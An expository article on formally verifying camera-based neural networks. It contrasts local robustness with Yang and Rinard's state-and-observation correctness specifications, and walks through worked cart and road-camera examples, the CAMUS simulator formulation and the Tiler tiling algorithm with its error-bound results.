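# Specifying correctness for vision networks with world states and observation processes

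## Why stability under small image changes is not correctness

A perception network is a neural network that estimates something about the world, such as the class of a road sign or the position of an aircraft on a runway, from raw sensor data, usually the pixels of a camera image. Formally verifying such a network means trying to prove mathematically that its estimates stay within stated limits for a whole set of inputs. The proof needs a specification that states precisely which inputs it covers and which outputs are acceptable for them. Specifications are hard to write for vision because whether an output is correct depends on the state of the world, and the input is only an array of numbers. *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (Yang and Rinard, 2019) proposes writing the specification in terms of the state of the world and how a camera turns that state into an image.

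In the main example, a camera looks down an idealised straight road. It can sit up to 40 length units to either side of the centreline (about 2 metres, since one unit is roughly 5 centimetres) and turn up to 60 degrees left or right. The network receives a grayscale image of 32 by 32 pixels, each with an intensity from 0 to 255, and returns the camera's sideways offset and viewing angle. It is therefore a function f from 1,024 numbers to two.

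### Testing, verification and soundness

Such a function is usually tested by running the network on pictures with known answers and counting the errors. Testing can show that the network fails, but each correct answer covers only the picture tested, and the number of possible 32-by-32-pixel pictures with 256 intensities has 2,467 digits. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019), which proposes using simulators to verify car vision, points out that testing can at best give statistical bounds on the absence of failures. It cites a fatal crash in which a car's camera failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky, a combination that a human test designer was unlikely to think of. Deliberately searching for failures helps only partly. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) notes that tests which disturb the input find single vulnerable inputs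 but do not analyse continuous sets of inputs.

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) splits a specification into a precondition, which defines the set of inputs to check, and a postcondition, which the output must satisfy for every input in that set. A verifier is a program that searches for a proof that the specification holds or for a counterexample, an input that satisfies the precondition but whose output violates the postcondition. It may run out of time before finding either.

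Many verifiers pass a whole set of images through a network at once in a simplified form, because the set is too large, or infinite, to check one image at a time. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which uses ranges in place of numbers. Suppose a network triples its input and then replaces negative results with zero. For inputs between 2 and 3, interval arithmetic returns the range 6 to 9, which is exactly right. Now suppose a network computes x and −x and adds them, so the true output is always 0. For x between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic adds the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 0 and returns −1 to 1, because it does not track that both ranges came from the same x.

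The range from −1 to 1 is an over-approximation, a set that contains every output the network can produce and some that it cannot. A method is sound if the set it returns never leaves out a possible output. A proof from a sound method can be trusted, but a failed attempt is inconclusive. In the example, the method can prove that the output stays below 2 but not that it stays below 0.5, although both are true.

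Verification software can give wrong answers even when the mathematics behind it is right. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on an annual contest that awards a verifier 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. One of its benchmarks contains deliberately hidden counterexamples to catch tools that claim proofs they do not have. Rounding can also cause errors, since many proofs assume exact real numbers, which computers do not use. Albarghouthi mentions work in which networks proved robust over the real numbers turned out not to be robust at the level of bits. But even a flawless verifier only proves the statement it is given, and for images that statement has usually been something other than correctness.

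### Local robustness

The property that researchers have studied most is local robustness. Choose a picture x₀ and a small distance ε. A classifier f is locally robust at x₀ if

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x₀‖ ≤ ε,  f(x′) = f(x₀).

The double bars stand for a distance between pictures, commonly the largest change in any single pixel, so that the pictures x′ fill a box around x₀. When the network returns a measurement instead of a class, exact equality asks too much. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give the looser version, in which the output may move by a small amount δ:

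for all x′ with ‖x′ − x₀‖ ≤ ε,  ‖f(x′) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ δ.

Stability under small image changes matters because even very accurate classifiers can change their answer when someone alters the pixels too slightly for a human to notice. An attacker could use this to make a car misread a sign. A robustness proof guarantees that no alteration inside the box changes the answer, including alterations that no tester tried.

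This remains current practice. One benchmark in the 2026 contest uses pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, to test whether two small vision transformers (a modern type of image network) keep their answer when every pixel may shift by up to 1/255 of its range. Another tests a network of 138 million parameters against changes ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values.

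Definitions of robustness differ in where the label for the central image x₀ comes from. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) and *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) both use the label that the network itself assigns to x₀, so their definitions don't require that label to be correct. Ladner and colleagues report that the two vision transformers have accuracies of 59.78% and 62.21% on unaltered images. For roughly four in ten of these images, a proof of robustness against the network's own label would therefore prove that the network stays wrong.

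### A stable output can be a wrong one

Yang and Rinard argue that robustness does not amount to correctness even in the more favourable case, where a person has labelled x₀.

The label specifies the right output for only one picture in the box, so relying on the proof means assuming that the label is also correct for the others. With road signs this assumption is mostly harmless, because a shift of one grey level is unlikely to turn one sign into another. With measurements it is never exactly true, because the offset changes whenever the camera moves sideways. Suppose two camera positions whose true offsets differ by D produce pictures x₀ and x′ within ε of each other, and a proof guarantees that the network's outputs on them differ by at most δ. If the stability requirement is strict enough that δ is smaller than D, it forces an error of at least (D − δ)/2 on at least one of the two pictures.

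Stability also doesn't prevent errors that have nothing to do with small changes. Suppose a network measures the road camera's offset well, and we add 10 to its output, which shifts every estimate about half a metre to one side. Any robustness proof for the old network still holds for the new one, because the formula compares f(x′) with f(x₀) and the added 10 cancels. A network that returns 0 for every picture is robust at any ε, even with δ equal to zero, but its error reaches 40 units, or about 2 metres, when the camera is at the edge of its range.

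A sensible engineer would not rely on the proof alone, and a few labelled test pictures would expose the errors in both of these networks. Accuracy on the labelled pictures and stability around them together limit the error nearby, provided that the correct output varies little within each box. They give no limit for a picture outside all the boxes.

We can roughly estimate the number of such pictures in the road scene from how quickly the image changes as the camera moves. Brightness rises from 0.3 on the road surface to 0.7 on the centreline across a ramp 2 units wide, about 10 centimetres. That is 102 grey levels in 100 millimetres on the scale from 0 to 255. A pixel aimed at the ramp therefore changes by about one grey level for each millimetre of sideways movement, and a box with an ε of one grey level reaches about a millimetre to either side of the labelled position. The camera's offsets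 span 4 metres, so closing all the gaps would take some 2,000 evenly spaced labelled pictures at a single viewing angle, and the angle varies too. A larger ε would close them with fewer pictures, but each box would then include camera positions whose true offsets differ more, and requiring a stable output would conflict with the error bound above.

Real scenes also change in ways that small pixel bounds do not cover. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) studied a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using images from a wing-mounted camera. They note that analyzing bounded pixel noise misses variations such as lighting conditions and skid marks on the runway, which can change many pixels by a lot without the aircraft moving.

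### Why nobody simply writes the specification in pixels

Some networks do not have this problem. The oldest benchmark in the field comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Its networks read five measurements, including the distance to an intruding aircraft and the speeds of both aircraft, and choose between "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the engineers who designed the software wrote down what the networks should do. For instance, a network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and closing in. Another property relies on the fact that the networks score each action and choose the one with the lowest score. If the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away and much slower than the aircraft itself, the score for "clear of conflict" must stay below 1,500.

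A verifier can use such rules directly as ranges on named quantities, and each rule covers a whole region of possible encounters with no labelled example at its centre. Albarghouthi warns that the ACAS Xu properties do not cover every scenario and that even an expert in collision avoidance might miss some. But an expert can at least read the properties and add to them. Yang and Rinard make the same point about networks that decide on loans or job applicants from listed features, where a fairness requirement can mention gender or race because those are inputs.

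Networks for aircraft taxiing can read either the aircraft's state or a camera image, which allows a direct comparison. A controller that reads the state needs two numbers, the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, while the controller that Katz and colleagues studied reads 128 pixels. They also trained a second network to imitate the camera, using images from positions within 11 metres of the centreline and headings within 30 degrees of it. That range of states takes one line to write, but they observe that specifying the corresponding set for the image-based controller would require defining "all images in pixel space that look like a runway".

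Nobody knows how to specify which images show a runway, and specifying which show a pedestrian is harder still. Girard-Satabin and colleagues consider the requirement that a car detect and avoid every pedestrian in view, whatever the weather or camera angle. Any array of pixel values is technically an image, but few arrays show anything meaningful, and no one can describe which ones do. Breaking the concept into parts does not help much. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) tries to define "pedestrian" in terms of leg, torso, arm and head, and finds that each of these is as unspecifiable as "pedestrian" itself.

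The postcondition has the same problem as the precondition. To check that a network has found all the pedestrians in a picture, a verifier needs their number and positions. A program that could extract this from the pixels without mistakes would itself be a perfect detector, and there would be no need to verify the network. People train networks for these tasks because they cannot specify the tasks formally.

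Katz and colleagues say these difficulties are why the verification community has concentrated on robustness, which anyone can state in pixels without knowing what a picture shows. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the inputs a network will receive in operation usually have no precise mathematical definition, so people approximate them with small regions around the pictures in a dataset. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) calls this practice "data-as-specification".

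Yang and Rinard avoid this problem by describing the world that produces the images. Someone who cannot list the possible pictures of a road can easily list the possible camera positions, and can often work out what the camera would record from each. Their specification has four parts that a robustness statement lacks: the states of the world in which the network has to work, the observations the sensor can make in each state, the true value of the quantity the network estimates, and a tolerance for error in the estimate. For the road camera, finding the true value requires no extra work, because the offset and angle that the network estimates are also the numbers that describe the state.

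## Defining correctness with states, observations and ground truth

Yang and Rinard define each of these four parts mathematically. We can illustrate the definitions with a sensor much simpler than a camera. Suppose a cart moves along a 10-metre track, and a sensor reports its position with an error of up to half a metre in either direction. A network receives the reading and should return the cart's true position, but it is badly calibrated and returns 1.1 times the reading.

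### States, observations and true values

The state space S is the set of all states of the world in which the network has to work. A few variables describe each state, and they can be continuous, like a position, or discrete, like the shape of a sign. For the cart, one number is enough, and S is the interval from 0 to 10. The state doesn't include the cart's speed or the sensor's temperature, so the observation process has to account for any effect they have on the reading.

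The observation process g takes a state s and returns g(s), the set of all inputs that the sensor may produce in that state. For the cart,

g(s) = [s − 0.5, s + 0.5],

so a cart at position 4 can give any reading from 3.5 to 4.5. A noise-free camera is a special case, in which g(s) contains a single image.

A set of possible readings doesn't show how likely each one is, but it is enough when the sensor's error has a limit. Gaussian noise has no limit, so every reading is possible in every state, however improbable. The set g(s) would then contain all readings, and no useful bound on the network's error could hold for all of them. For such sensors, Yang and Rinard let g(s) be a probability distribution instead. This gives a weaker guarantee that, in each state, the network's error stays within the bound with at least some chosen probability, such as 99.9%.

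The ground truth function λ takes a state and returns the value that the network should output. For the cart, λ(s) = s. In other problems, λ returns only part of the state. In Yang and Rinard's second example, a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams, faces a sign, and a network has to decide whether the sign is a square, a triangle or a circle. A state consists of the sensor's distance from the sign (30 to 60 units), its angle to the sign (up to 45 degrees either way) and the shape. λ returns only the shape, but the state has to include the distance and angle because the laser measurements depend on them.

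λ takes the state as input, not the sensor data, so evaluating it involves no perception, and the correct answer is known before the image exists. An ordinary photograph, by contrast, is labeled by a person who looks at it and may make a mistake.

### From states to inputs

The network receives an input and never the state itself, so the specification also has to define what counts as correct for an input. The target input space contains every input that some state in S can produce:

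X̃ = { x : x ∈ g(s) for some s ∈ S }.

In 2019 Yang and Rinard called this the feasible input space. For the cart it runs from −0.5 to 10.5, slightly beyond both ends of the track, because a reading can be half a metre too high or too low. A reading of 12 lies outside this space, so the network may return anything for it without violating the specification.

The set of possible truths for an input x contains the true values of all the states that could have produced it:

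f̂(x) = { λ(s) : s ∈ S and x ∈ g(s) }.

A reading of 5 can come from any position between 4.5 and 5.5, so any of these could be the true position. The range is narrower near the ends of the track. A reading of 10.2 can only come from positions between 9.7 and 10, and a reading of 10.5 can only come from position 10 exactly.

The output error is the largest distance between the network's output f(x) and any possible truth:

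e(x) = max { d(f(x), y) : y ∈ f̂(x) }.

The function d measures the size of an error. For measurements, Yang and Rinard use the absolute difference |f(x) − y|. For classes, they set d to 0 if the answer is right and 1 if it is wrong. When a network returns several quantities, they treat each output as if it came from a separate network.

When the reading is 5, the cart's network returns 5.5. This is exactly right if the cart is at 5.5 but off by 1 if the cart is at 4.5. Both positions can produce this reading, so a guarantee for it has to cover the larger error, and the output error is 1. For the same reason, e(x) is 1 for any input that two different classes could produce, whichever class the network predicts.

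Part of the error therefore comes from the sensor. The true values that can produce a reading of 5 span a metre, so even the best output, 5, can be half a metre off. No network using this sensor could meet a tolerance below half a metre.

With these definitions, the requirement for correctness is short:

e(x) ≤ Δ for every x ∈ X̃.

The tolerance Δ depends on how much error the system using the output can tolerate. Unlike local robustness, this requirement doesn't depend on a labelled image or a radius ε around it. It also rules out the network that adds 10 to every estimate of the road camera's offset, because the formula compares each output with the true value.

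Correctness in this sense implies limited stability. If one state can produce two different inputs, both outputs must lie within Δ of the same true value, so they differ by at most 2Δ. This guarantee covers only changes that the observation process g allows. If an attacker alters an image in another way, the result may lie outside the target input space, where the specification doesn't constrain the output.

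### Why the specification stays implicit

In Yang and Rinard's terms, the specification consists of the target input space X̃ and the mapping f̂ from inputs to possible truths. For the cart, we can write both as intervals. For a camera, writing down X̃ would mean listing every possible image, which nobody can do. Computing f̂(x) would mean inverting g to find all the states that could have produced the image x, which is what people train the network to do, at least approximately.

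So Yang and Rinard specify S, g and λ and leave X̃ and f̂ implicit. This is enough because checking a single state uses g only in the forward direction. You choose a state, generate the inputs it can produce, run the network on them and compare the outputs with λ(s).

The backward direction gets harder as the number of variables grows. The road scene has only two, offset and angle, so a fine search over them could find most of the states that match a given picture. With ten variables and just 100 values for each, the same search would have to try 10²⁰ combinations.

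Approximate inverses can be useful while a system is running. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) try to stop simulated cars from acting on bad estimates of their position in the lane and their distance from the car ahead. Given an estimate, they look for all the states that could have led to it under some combination of weather and lighting, and let the controller act on the riskiest one. This set of states resembles the set of possible truths, but it is based on the perception software's output instead of the image. They call computing the set directly a complex task, and instead train a neural network to approximate it from data. The correction preserved safety in 33 of 45 scenarios where the uncorrected system had violated it. They suggest that it failed in the other 12 because the learned sets were not fully accurate. An error bound based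 on such a set could be too low, because the set might omit the state with the largest error. A verifier that only runs g forwards avoids this risk.

### The worst error is the same by input and by state

Checking states one at a time gives an error for each state, while the requirement is about the error for each input. Let E(s) be the largest error that the network can make in state s:

E(s) = max { d(f(x), λ(s)) : x ∈ g(s) }.

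We can see how E(s) relates to e(x) by putting the errors in a table, with a row for each state and a column for each input. Each cell contains the network's error when that state produces that input. The table below does this for three of the cart's positions and three readings. For example, at a reading of 10 the network returns 11, which is 1.5 metres off if the cart is at 9.5 and 1 metre off if it is at 10.

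| | Reading 9.5 | Reading 10 | Reading 10.5 | Worst error for this position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 9 | 1.45 | impossible | impossible | 1.45 |
| Position 9.5 | 0.95 | 1.50 | impossible | 1.50 |
| Position 10 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| Worst error for this reading | 1.45 | 1.50 | 1.55 | **1.55** |

The output error e(x) is the largest number in a column, and E(s) is the largest number in a row. These can differ: the worst error at position 9.5 is 1.50, but at a reading of 9.5 it is 1.45. The largest of all the column maxima, however, is simply the largest number in the table, and so is the largest of all the row maxima. The same argument works for any S, g and λ:

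max { e(x) : x ∈ X̃ } = max { E(s) : s ∈ S }.

A verifier can therefore go through the listed states and obtain a bound that holds for all the target inputs, without needing a list of them.

For the cart we can calculate both errors completely. At a reading x of 0.5 or more, the network returns 1.1x. The possible truth farthest from this output is x − 0.5, so

e(x) = 1.1x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5 + 0.1x.

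For readings below 0.5 the error never exceeds 0.55. At a position s, the worst reading is the highest one, s + 0.5, for which the network returns 1.1s + 0.55, so

E(s) = (1.1s + 0.55) − s = 0.55 + 0.1s.

The two differ slightly in the middle of the track, where e(5) is 1.00 and E(5) is 1.05. Both reach their maximum of 1.55 when the cart is at position 10, the sensor reads 10.5 and the network returns 11.55. With a tolerance of 1.5 metres, the network fails.

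It fails only for readings above 10, which only positions above 9.5 can produce. The cart's operator, who sees the reading but not the true position, can rely on the limit on readings, because a reading of 10 or less guarantees an error of at most 1.5 metres. A track designer could use the limit on positions and put a barrier at 9.5. Yang and Rinard likewise allow for verifying a network on only part of the target input space, since it is not always possible to make a network correct everywhere.

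### How the same network can pass

We can make the failing network pass by changing either S or g. Suppose the specification only covers positions from 0 to 9. The highest possible reading is then 9.5, which occurs when the cart is at 9, and the network returns 10.45. The worst error falls to 1.45, which is within the tolerance.

Now suppose the track keeps its full length, but the sensor's error is at most 0.25 metres instead of 0.5. The highest reading is 10.25, for which the network returns 11.275. The worst error is 1.275, so the network passes again.

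The network multiplies its input by 1.1 in all three cases. Physically shortening the track or installing a better sensor makes the cart's position estimates more reliable. Changing only the numbers in the specification does not, because the old sensor can still read 10.5 when the cart is at 10, and the estimate will still be 1.55 metres off. The proof remains valid but no longer covers that case.

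Enlarging S adds rows to the table of errors, and enlarging g(s) adds cells, so neither can lower the worst error. An engineer who is unsure how accurate a sensor is can therefore overestimate its error. The resulting bound will still be valid, although it may exceed the tolerance.

The choice of S can even change the error at a single reading. With the full track, a reading of 3 can come from any position between 2.5 and 3.5. The network returns 3.3, so its output error is 0.8, reached at position 2.5. If S only contains positions from 3 to 10, the reading can only come from positions between 3 and 3.5, and the error drops to 0.3. The network, sensor and reading haven't changed, but the specification now excludes the positions where the error was largest.

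### The road-camera specification

For the road camera, a state is a pair of numbers, the offset δ from the centreline and the viewing angle θ:

S = { (δ, θ) : −40 ≤ δ ≤ 40 and −60° ≤ θ ≤ 60° }.

The side lines of the road are 50 units from the centreline, so the camera stays at least 10 units, or about half a metre, inside them. The camera's height is fixed, and its position along the road needs no variable because the idealised road looks the same along its whole length. Weather and other vehicles have no variables either, since the scene contains only a road, its lines and a black sky.

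The observation process g describes how the camera forms an image. For each pixel, Yang and Rinard follow a ray into the scene, take the brightness of the point it hits, and convert that brightness to a scale from 0 to 255. The camera has no noise, so g(δ, θ) contains exactly one greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels. The target input space is the set of images the camera can take from positions and angles in S. These are a tiny fraction of all possible arrays of 1,024 pixel values, because two numbers, δ and θ, determine each image.

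The ground truth function leaves the state unchanged:

λ(δ, θ) = (δ, θ).

An offset in length units and an angle in degrees need separate tolerances, which we can call Δ₁ and Δ₂. If f₁ and f₂ are the network's two outputs, the requirement is

|f₁(x) − δ| ≤ Δ₁ and |f₂(x) − θ| ≤ Δ₂ for every (δ, θ) ∈ S and every x ∈ g(δ, θ).

This version ranges over states instead of inputs, which is equivalent because the worst error is the same either way. Yang and Rinard proved that their network satisfies it with tolerances of 12.66 units and 7.13 degrees.

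### Taking the specification from a simulator

Girard-Satabin and colleagues arrived at a similar formulation in CAMUS later in 2019, apparently independently, since they do not cite Yang and Rinard. They start from the car industry's existing use of simulators to train and test perception networks. A simulator takes a configuration s, which might specify the road layout, the weather and every pedestrian's position, and produces an image g(s). The simulator defines what its pedestrians look like, and the configuration specifies where they are.

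One of their requirements is that a perception network p should recover the configuration from the image:

p(g(s)) = s for every s ∈ S.

They expect exact recovery to be difficult and consider it unnecessary if the rest of the system can handle small errors. Their relaxed version therefore allows a tolerance ε, which here limits the error of the estimate and not a change in the pixels:

‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε for every s ∈ S.

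This is essentially Yang and Rinard's requirement for the case where each state produces exactly one image and λ returns the whole state. No network can satisfy the exact version if two configurations produce the same image, because it can give only one answer for that image. The relaxed version can still hold, as long as the two configurations differ by at most 2ε.

CAMUS has no separate ground truth function, but Girard-Satabin and colleagues discuss having the network output only the relevant parameters, such as the number and locations of pedestrians, and ignore others, such as decorative details. This would also let them check one network against several simulators with different parameters. They would map each simulator's configuration to the same few quantities, and this mapping would serve the same purpose as λ.

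The two formulations also treat randomness differently. Yang and Rinard's g returns a set, so it can include bounded sensor noise directly. In CAMUS the simulator returns one image per configuration, and Girard-Satabin and colleagues leave random simulators to future work. For bounded noise the difference is mostly notational, because the configuration can include the noise as an extra variable. For the cart, a configuration would be a position s and a sensor error n between −0.5 and 0.5. The simulator would return the reading s + n, and the network would only have to recover s.

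CAMUS is more general in what it can require of the output. Its basic form is

Φ(s, p(g(s))) for every s ∈ S,

where Φ can be any property that relates the configuration to the output, and not only a limit on the distance between them. For example, Φ could require a car to avoid every pedestrian in the configuration. For cases like this Girard-Satabin and colleagues suggest splitting the software into a perception part, which recovers the relevant facts from the image, and a reasoning part, which decides what to do. Engineers would then need to verify the perception part only once and could check the reasoning part again for each country's traffic rules. The drawback is that many driving networks learn to go directly from images to actions and have no such division. Girard-Satabin and colleagues acknowledge that separating the two may seem like a step backwards, but argue that it is worthwhile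 for safety.

A proof of this kind needs a mathematical description of the simulator as well as the network. A realistic simulator may have thousands or millions of parameters. Girard-Satabin and colleagues built a tool that translates neural networks into logical formulas, but left the translation of simulators for later. Their experiment uses black-and-white images of 3 by 3, 5 by 5 and 7 by 7 pixels, in which white pixels represent obstacles. The network should output a command for the car to change direction whenever there is an obstacle in the bottom half of the image. Because each pixel is either 0 or 1, they could describe the possible images directly in pixels. The experiment therefore does not test the harder step of including a simulator in the proof.

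The general-purpose solver Z3 proved that the network never misses an obstacle, taking 0.04 seconds for the smallest images, 30 seconds for the middle size and 434 seconds for the largest. A second solver, CVC4, handled the two smaller sizes but timed out after an hour on the largest. The researchers counted 19,650 possible images of 7 by 7 pixels, few enough to test every one. Yang and Rinard's images have 1,024 pixels, but their scene is simple. A few matrix multiplications give the point in the scene that each pixel shows, so they could include the whole observation process in the verification.

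## Computing an error bound that covers every image

The road camera can be in infinitely many positions, so a verifier can't run the network on the image from each one. Yang and Rinard's algorithm, Tiler, divides the state space into finitely many small regions, or tiles, and computes an error bound for each tile that holds for every state in it. The largest of these bounds holds for every image the camera can take.

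### The five steps

Tiler needs the network f and the three parts of the specification, S, g and λ. It works as follows:

1. Divide S into state tiles. They may overlap but must not leave gaps. For the road camera, each tile is a small rectangle of offsets and angles.
2. For each tile, find a range [l, u] that contains the true value of every state in the tile.
3. Find a bounding box that contains every image the camera can take from the tile. For the road camera, the box consists of one brightness range for each pixel.
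4. Find a range [l′, u′] that contains the network's output for every image in the box.
5. Compute the largest possible distance between a value in the output range and a value in the truth range:

e = max(u′ − l, u − l′).

The third step is necessary because programs that bound a network's output accept only simple sets of inputs, and the exact set of images from a tile is rarely simple.

Suppose a tile covers offsets from 10.0 to 10.1, and the network's offset estimates for the images in its box range from 9.4 to 10.9. An estimate could be too high by at most 10.9 − 10.0 = 0.9, or too low by at most 10.1 − 9.4 = 0.7. The error bound for the tile is the larger of the two, 0.9 units. Tiler computes a separate bound for the angle in the same way.

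No tile's bound depends on any other's, so many processors can work on different tiles at once.

### Why the bound is sound

Yang and Rinard prove that the bound is sound if four conditions hold:

- Every target input belongs to at least one input tile, meaning the set of inputs that one state tile can produce.
- For every possible truth of an input, at least one of the tiles that contain the input has that truth in its range [l, u].
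- Each bounding box contains its whole input tile.
- Each range [l′, u′] contains the network's output for every input in the box.

The first two conditions hold if the state tiles cover S and each truth range is correct for its tile. The last two allow the box and the output range to be too large but never too small.

The proof is short. Take any state s in S and any image x that the camera can take in that state. Some tile contains s, so its truth range contains λ(s). Its bounding box contains x, so its output range contains f(x). It follows that

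f(x) − λ(s) ≤ u′ − l and λ(s) − f(x) ≤ u − l′.

The error |f(x) − λ(s)| is therefore at most e for that tile. Since s and x were arbitrary, the largest e over all tiles bounds the error for every state and every image.

Tiler can also give a tighter bound for a particular image by taking the largest e among the tiles whose boxes contain it. It uses all of these tiles because different states can produce the same image. For example, the cart in the previous section has a sensor that is off by up to half a metre and a network that multiplies the reading by 1.1. With tiles 1 metre wide, a reading of 5 can come from the tile between 4 and 5, which has a bound of 2.05, or from the tile between 5 and 6, which has a bound of 2.15, so the bound for this reading is 2.15. Yang and Rinard store the boxes for this lookup and also use them at run time to flag images that the specification doesn't cover.

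### Finding the range of each pixel

To build a bounding box, Tiler needs the darkest and brightest values each pixel can take as the camera moves within a tile. For the road scene, Yang and Rinard find these values by following each pixel's ray.

The upper 16 rows of the image always show the black sky, so those pixels stay at 0. In the lower 16 rows, each ray hits the road. The road's brightness depends only on X, the sideways distance from the centreline, so X is all we need to know about the point the ray hits. Multiplying out the matrices that describe the camera gives

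X = δ + (20 / b)(a cos θ − sin θ).

Here 20 is the camera's height, a is how far the pixel lies to the right of the middle of the image, and b is how far it lies below the middle. The distances a and b are measured in units of the camera's focal length.

Moving the camera sideways shifts X by the same amount, so the smallest and largest X occur at the smallest and largest offsets in the tile. Turning the camera also shifts X, and the shift changes direction only at the angle where the ray points straight across the road. Computing X at the tile's four corners, and at two more points on its edges if the tile includes that angle, therefore gives the smallest and largest X. The pixel's range runs from the lowest to the highest brightness between those two values.

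One tile covers offsets from 10.0 to 10.1 and angles from 0 to 0.1 degrees. One pixel in the bottom row has a = −1.04 and b = 2.48, so its ray hits the road just to the left of the camera, at the edge of the centreline. Within the tile, X varies from 1.60 to 1.71. The brightness there falls from 0.7 to 0.3 over 2 units, so the pixel's value ranges from about 142 to 148 on a 0 to 255 scale.

Pixels just below the horizon can vary much more. Their rays hit the road about 250 units (12.5 metres) ahead, where turning the camera by 0.1 degrees moves the point sideways by 0.44 units. The change in offset adds another 0.1 units. If the ray hits the edge of a side line, where the brightness rises from 0.3 to 1.0 over 2 units, the pixel can change by about 48 grey levels within a single tile.

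Six points per pixel are enough only because the scene is so simple. In *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues compute such ranges for scenes made of coloured triangles by modifying rendering methods from computer graphics. They call the result an interval image.

### Bounding the network's output

Once Tiler has a bounding box, it must find the range of the network's output given a range for each pixel. Robustness verification involves the same problem, so Yang and Rinard could use the method that Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) developed for it in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*.

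The road network mostly computes weighted sums. Its only other operation is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

z = max(v, 0).

A mixed-integer linear program is an optimisation problem in which all the constraints are linear and some of the variables must be whole numbers. To express a ReLU in this form, the method adds a variable a that must be either 0 or 1. If v is known to lie between −2 and 3, the constraints are

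z ≥ v, z ≥ 0, z ≤ 3a, z ≤ v + 2(1 − a).

When a is 1, the first and last constraints force z to equal v. When a is 0, the second and third force z to be 0, and the first then requires v to be 0 or less. Together the two cases reproduce the ReLU exactly.

The solver then searches the box for the images that give the highest and lowest outputs. For the road camera, Tiler runs four of these searches per tile, two for the offset and two for the angle.

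The variables that must be 0 or 1 make these problems hard. With k of them there are up to 2ᵏ combinations, and the road network has thousands of ReLUs. Many of these ReLUs don't need such a variable. If v can't be positive anywhere in the box, z is always 0, and if v can't be negative there, z always equals v. ReLUs of either kind are called stable, and the solver can treat them as ordinary linear operations.

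To find the stable ReLUs, the program has to bound each v before solving the main problem. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake begin with fast methods, such as interval arithmetic, that give rough bounds. They use slower, more accurate methods only where a better bound could still simplify the problem. For example, once they know that v can't be positive, they stop refining its bounds, because z will be 0 whatever they are. Yang and Rinard do this work once per tile and reuse the results for all four problems.

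A faster alternative is to drop the requirement that a be a whole number and accept a looser result. In lecture slides on the subject, Yang and Rinard, in *Verification of Deep Learning Models*, describe replacing an unstable ReLU with three linear constraints. For v between −2 and 3, these are

z ≥ v, z ≥ 0, z ≤ 0.6(v + 2).

At v = 0 the ReLU returns 0, but these constraints allow any value up to 1.2. The resulting output range is still sound, but it may be wider than necessary. The mixed-integer method instead finds the exact output range for the box.

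### Tiles for classes

For a network that outputs a class, such as the shape of a sign, step 2 gives a set of classes instead of a range. If a tile contains states from more than one class, Tiler can't verify it, so tiles should not cross the boundary between classes.

A classifier usually computes a score for each class and picks the highest. In 2019, Yang and Rinard computed a range for each score and counted a tile as verified if the lowest score of the true class was above the highest score of every other class. This check can fail even when the classifier is right on every image in the tile. Suppose the true class scores 5 + t and another class scores 3 + t, where t depends on the image and ranges from 0 to 4. The ranges, 5 to 9 and 3 to 7, overlap, so the check fails even though the true class always scores 2 higher.

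In the revised version, Yang and Rinard have the solver minimise the difference between the two scores. In this example it returns 2, which proves that the true class always has the higher score.

### Results for the road camera

Yang and Rinard tested Tiler on a small convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image. The network has two layers with 16 and 32 filters, followed by a layer of 100 units and the two outputs. They trained it on 130,000 images from their simulated camera and used another 1,000 to decide when to stop training. The training positions had offsets of up to 50 units and angles of up to 70 degrees, a wider range than the specification covers.

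They divided the state space into tiles of 0.1 units by 0.1 degrees. With 800 intervals of offset and 1,200 of angle, this gave 960,000 tiles and 3.84 million optimisation problems, four for each tile. Solving them took about 15 hours on 40 processors, or a little over half a second of processor time per problem.

The tolerances in the previous section, 12.66 units and 7.13 degrees, are the largest error bounds among all the tiles. They are 15.8% and 5.94% of the ranges the network has to measure.

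An offset error of 12.66 units, or about 63 centimetres, would be serious for a car, but in 99% of the state space the error is guaranteed to be below 2.65 units, or about 13 centimetres. A system that can avoid or detect the remaining positions could rely on this smaller limit.

The network's actual errors may be smaller than these bounds. To check, Yang and Rinard sampled positions 0.05 units and 0.05 degrees apart within each tile, generated the images and measured the network's errors. The largest errors were 9.12 units and 4.08 degrees.

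| | Largest error found by sampling | Bound proved by Tiler |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | 9.12 units | 12.66 units |
| Angle | 4.08° | 7.13° |

The true maximum lies between the two figures in each row. The network's maximum offset error is therefore at least 46 centimetres, and a better verifier could lower the bound by at most 3.54 units. The difference is usually smaller within individual tiles. In 99% of the state space, the bound exceeds the largest sampled error by less than 1.41 units for the offset and less than 1.9 degrees for the angle. Yang and Rinard mapped these differences and found that most regions with high bounds have them because the network actually makes large errors there.

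### Why the bounds exceed the actual errors

Part of the difference arises in step 5, where Tiler compares two ranges without tracking which output belongs to which state. Suppose a network always returns the exact offset. For the tile from 10.0 to 10.1, its outputs range from 10.0 to 10.1, even if the box contains no extra images. Tiler must allow for an output of 10.1 when the true offset is 10.0, so it returns a bound of 0.1 even though the network's error is always zero. Interval arithmetic overestimates the range of x + (−x) for the same reason.

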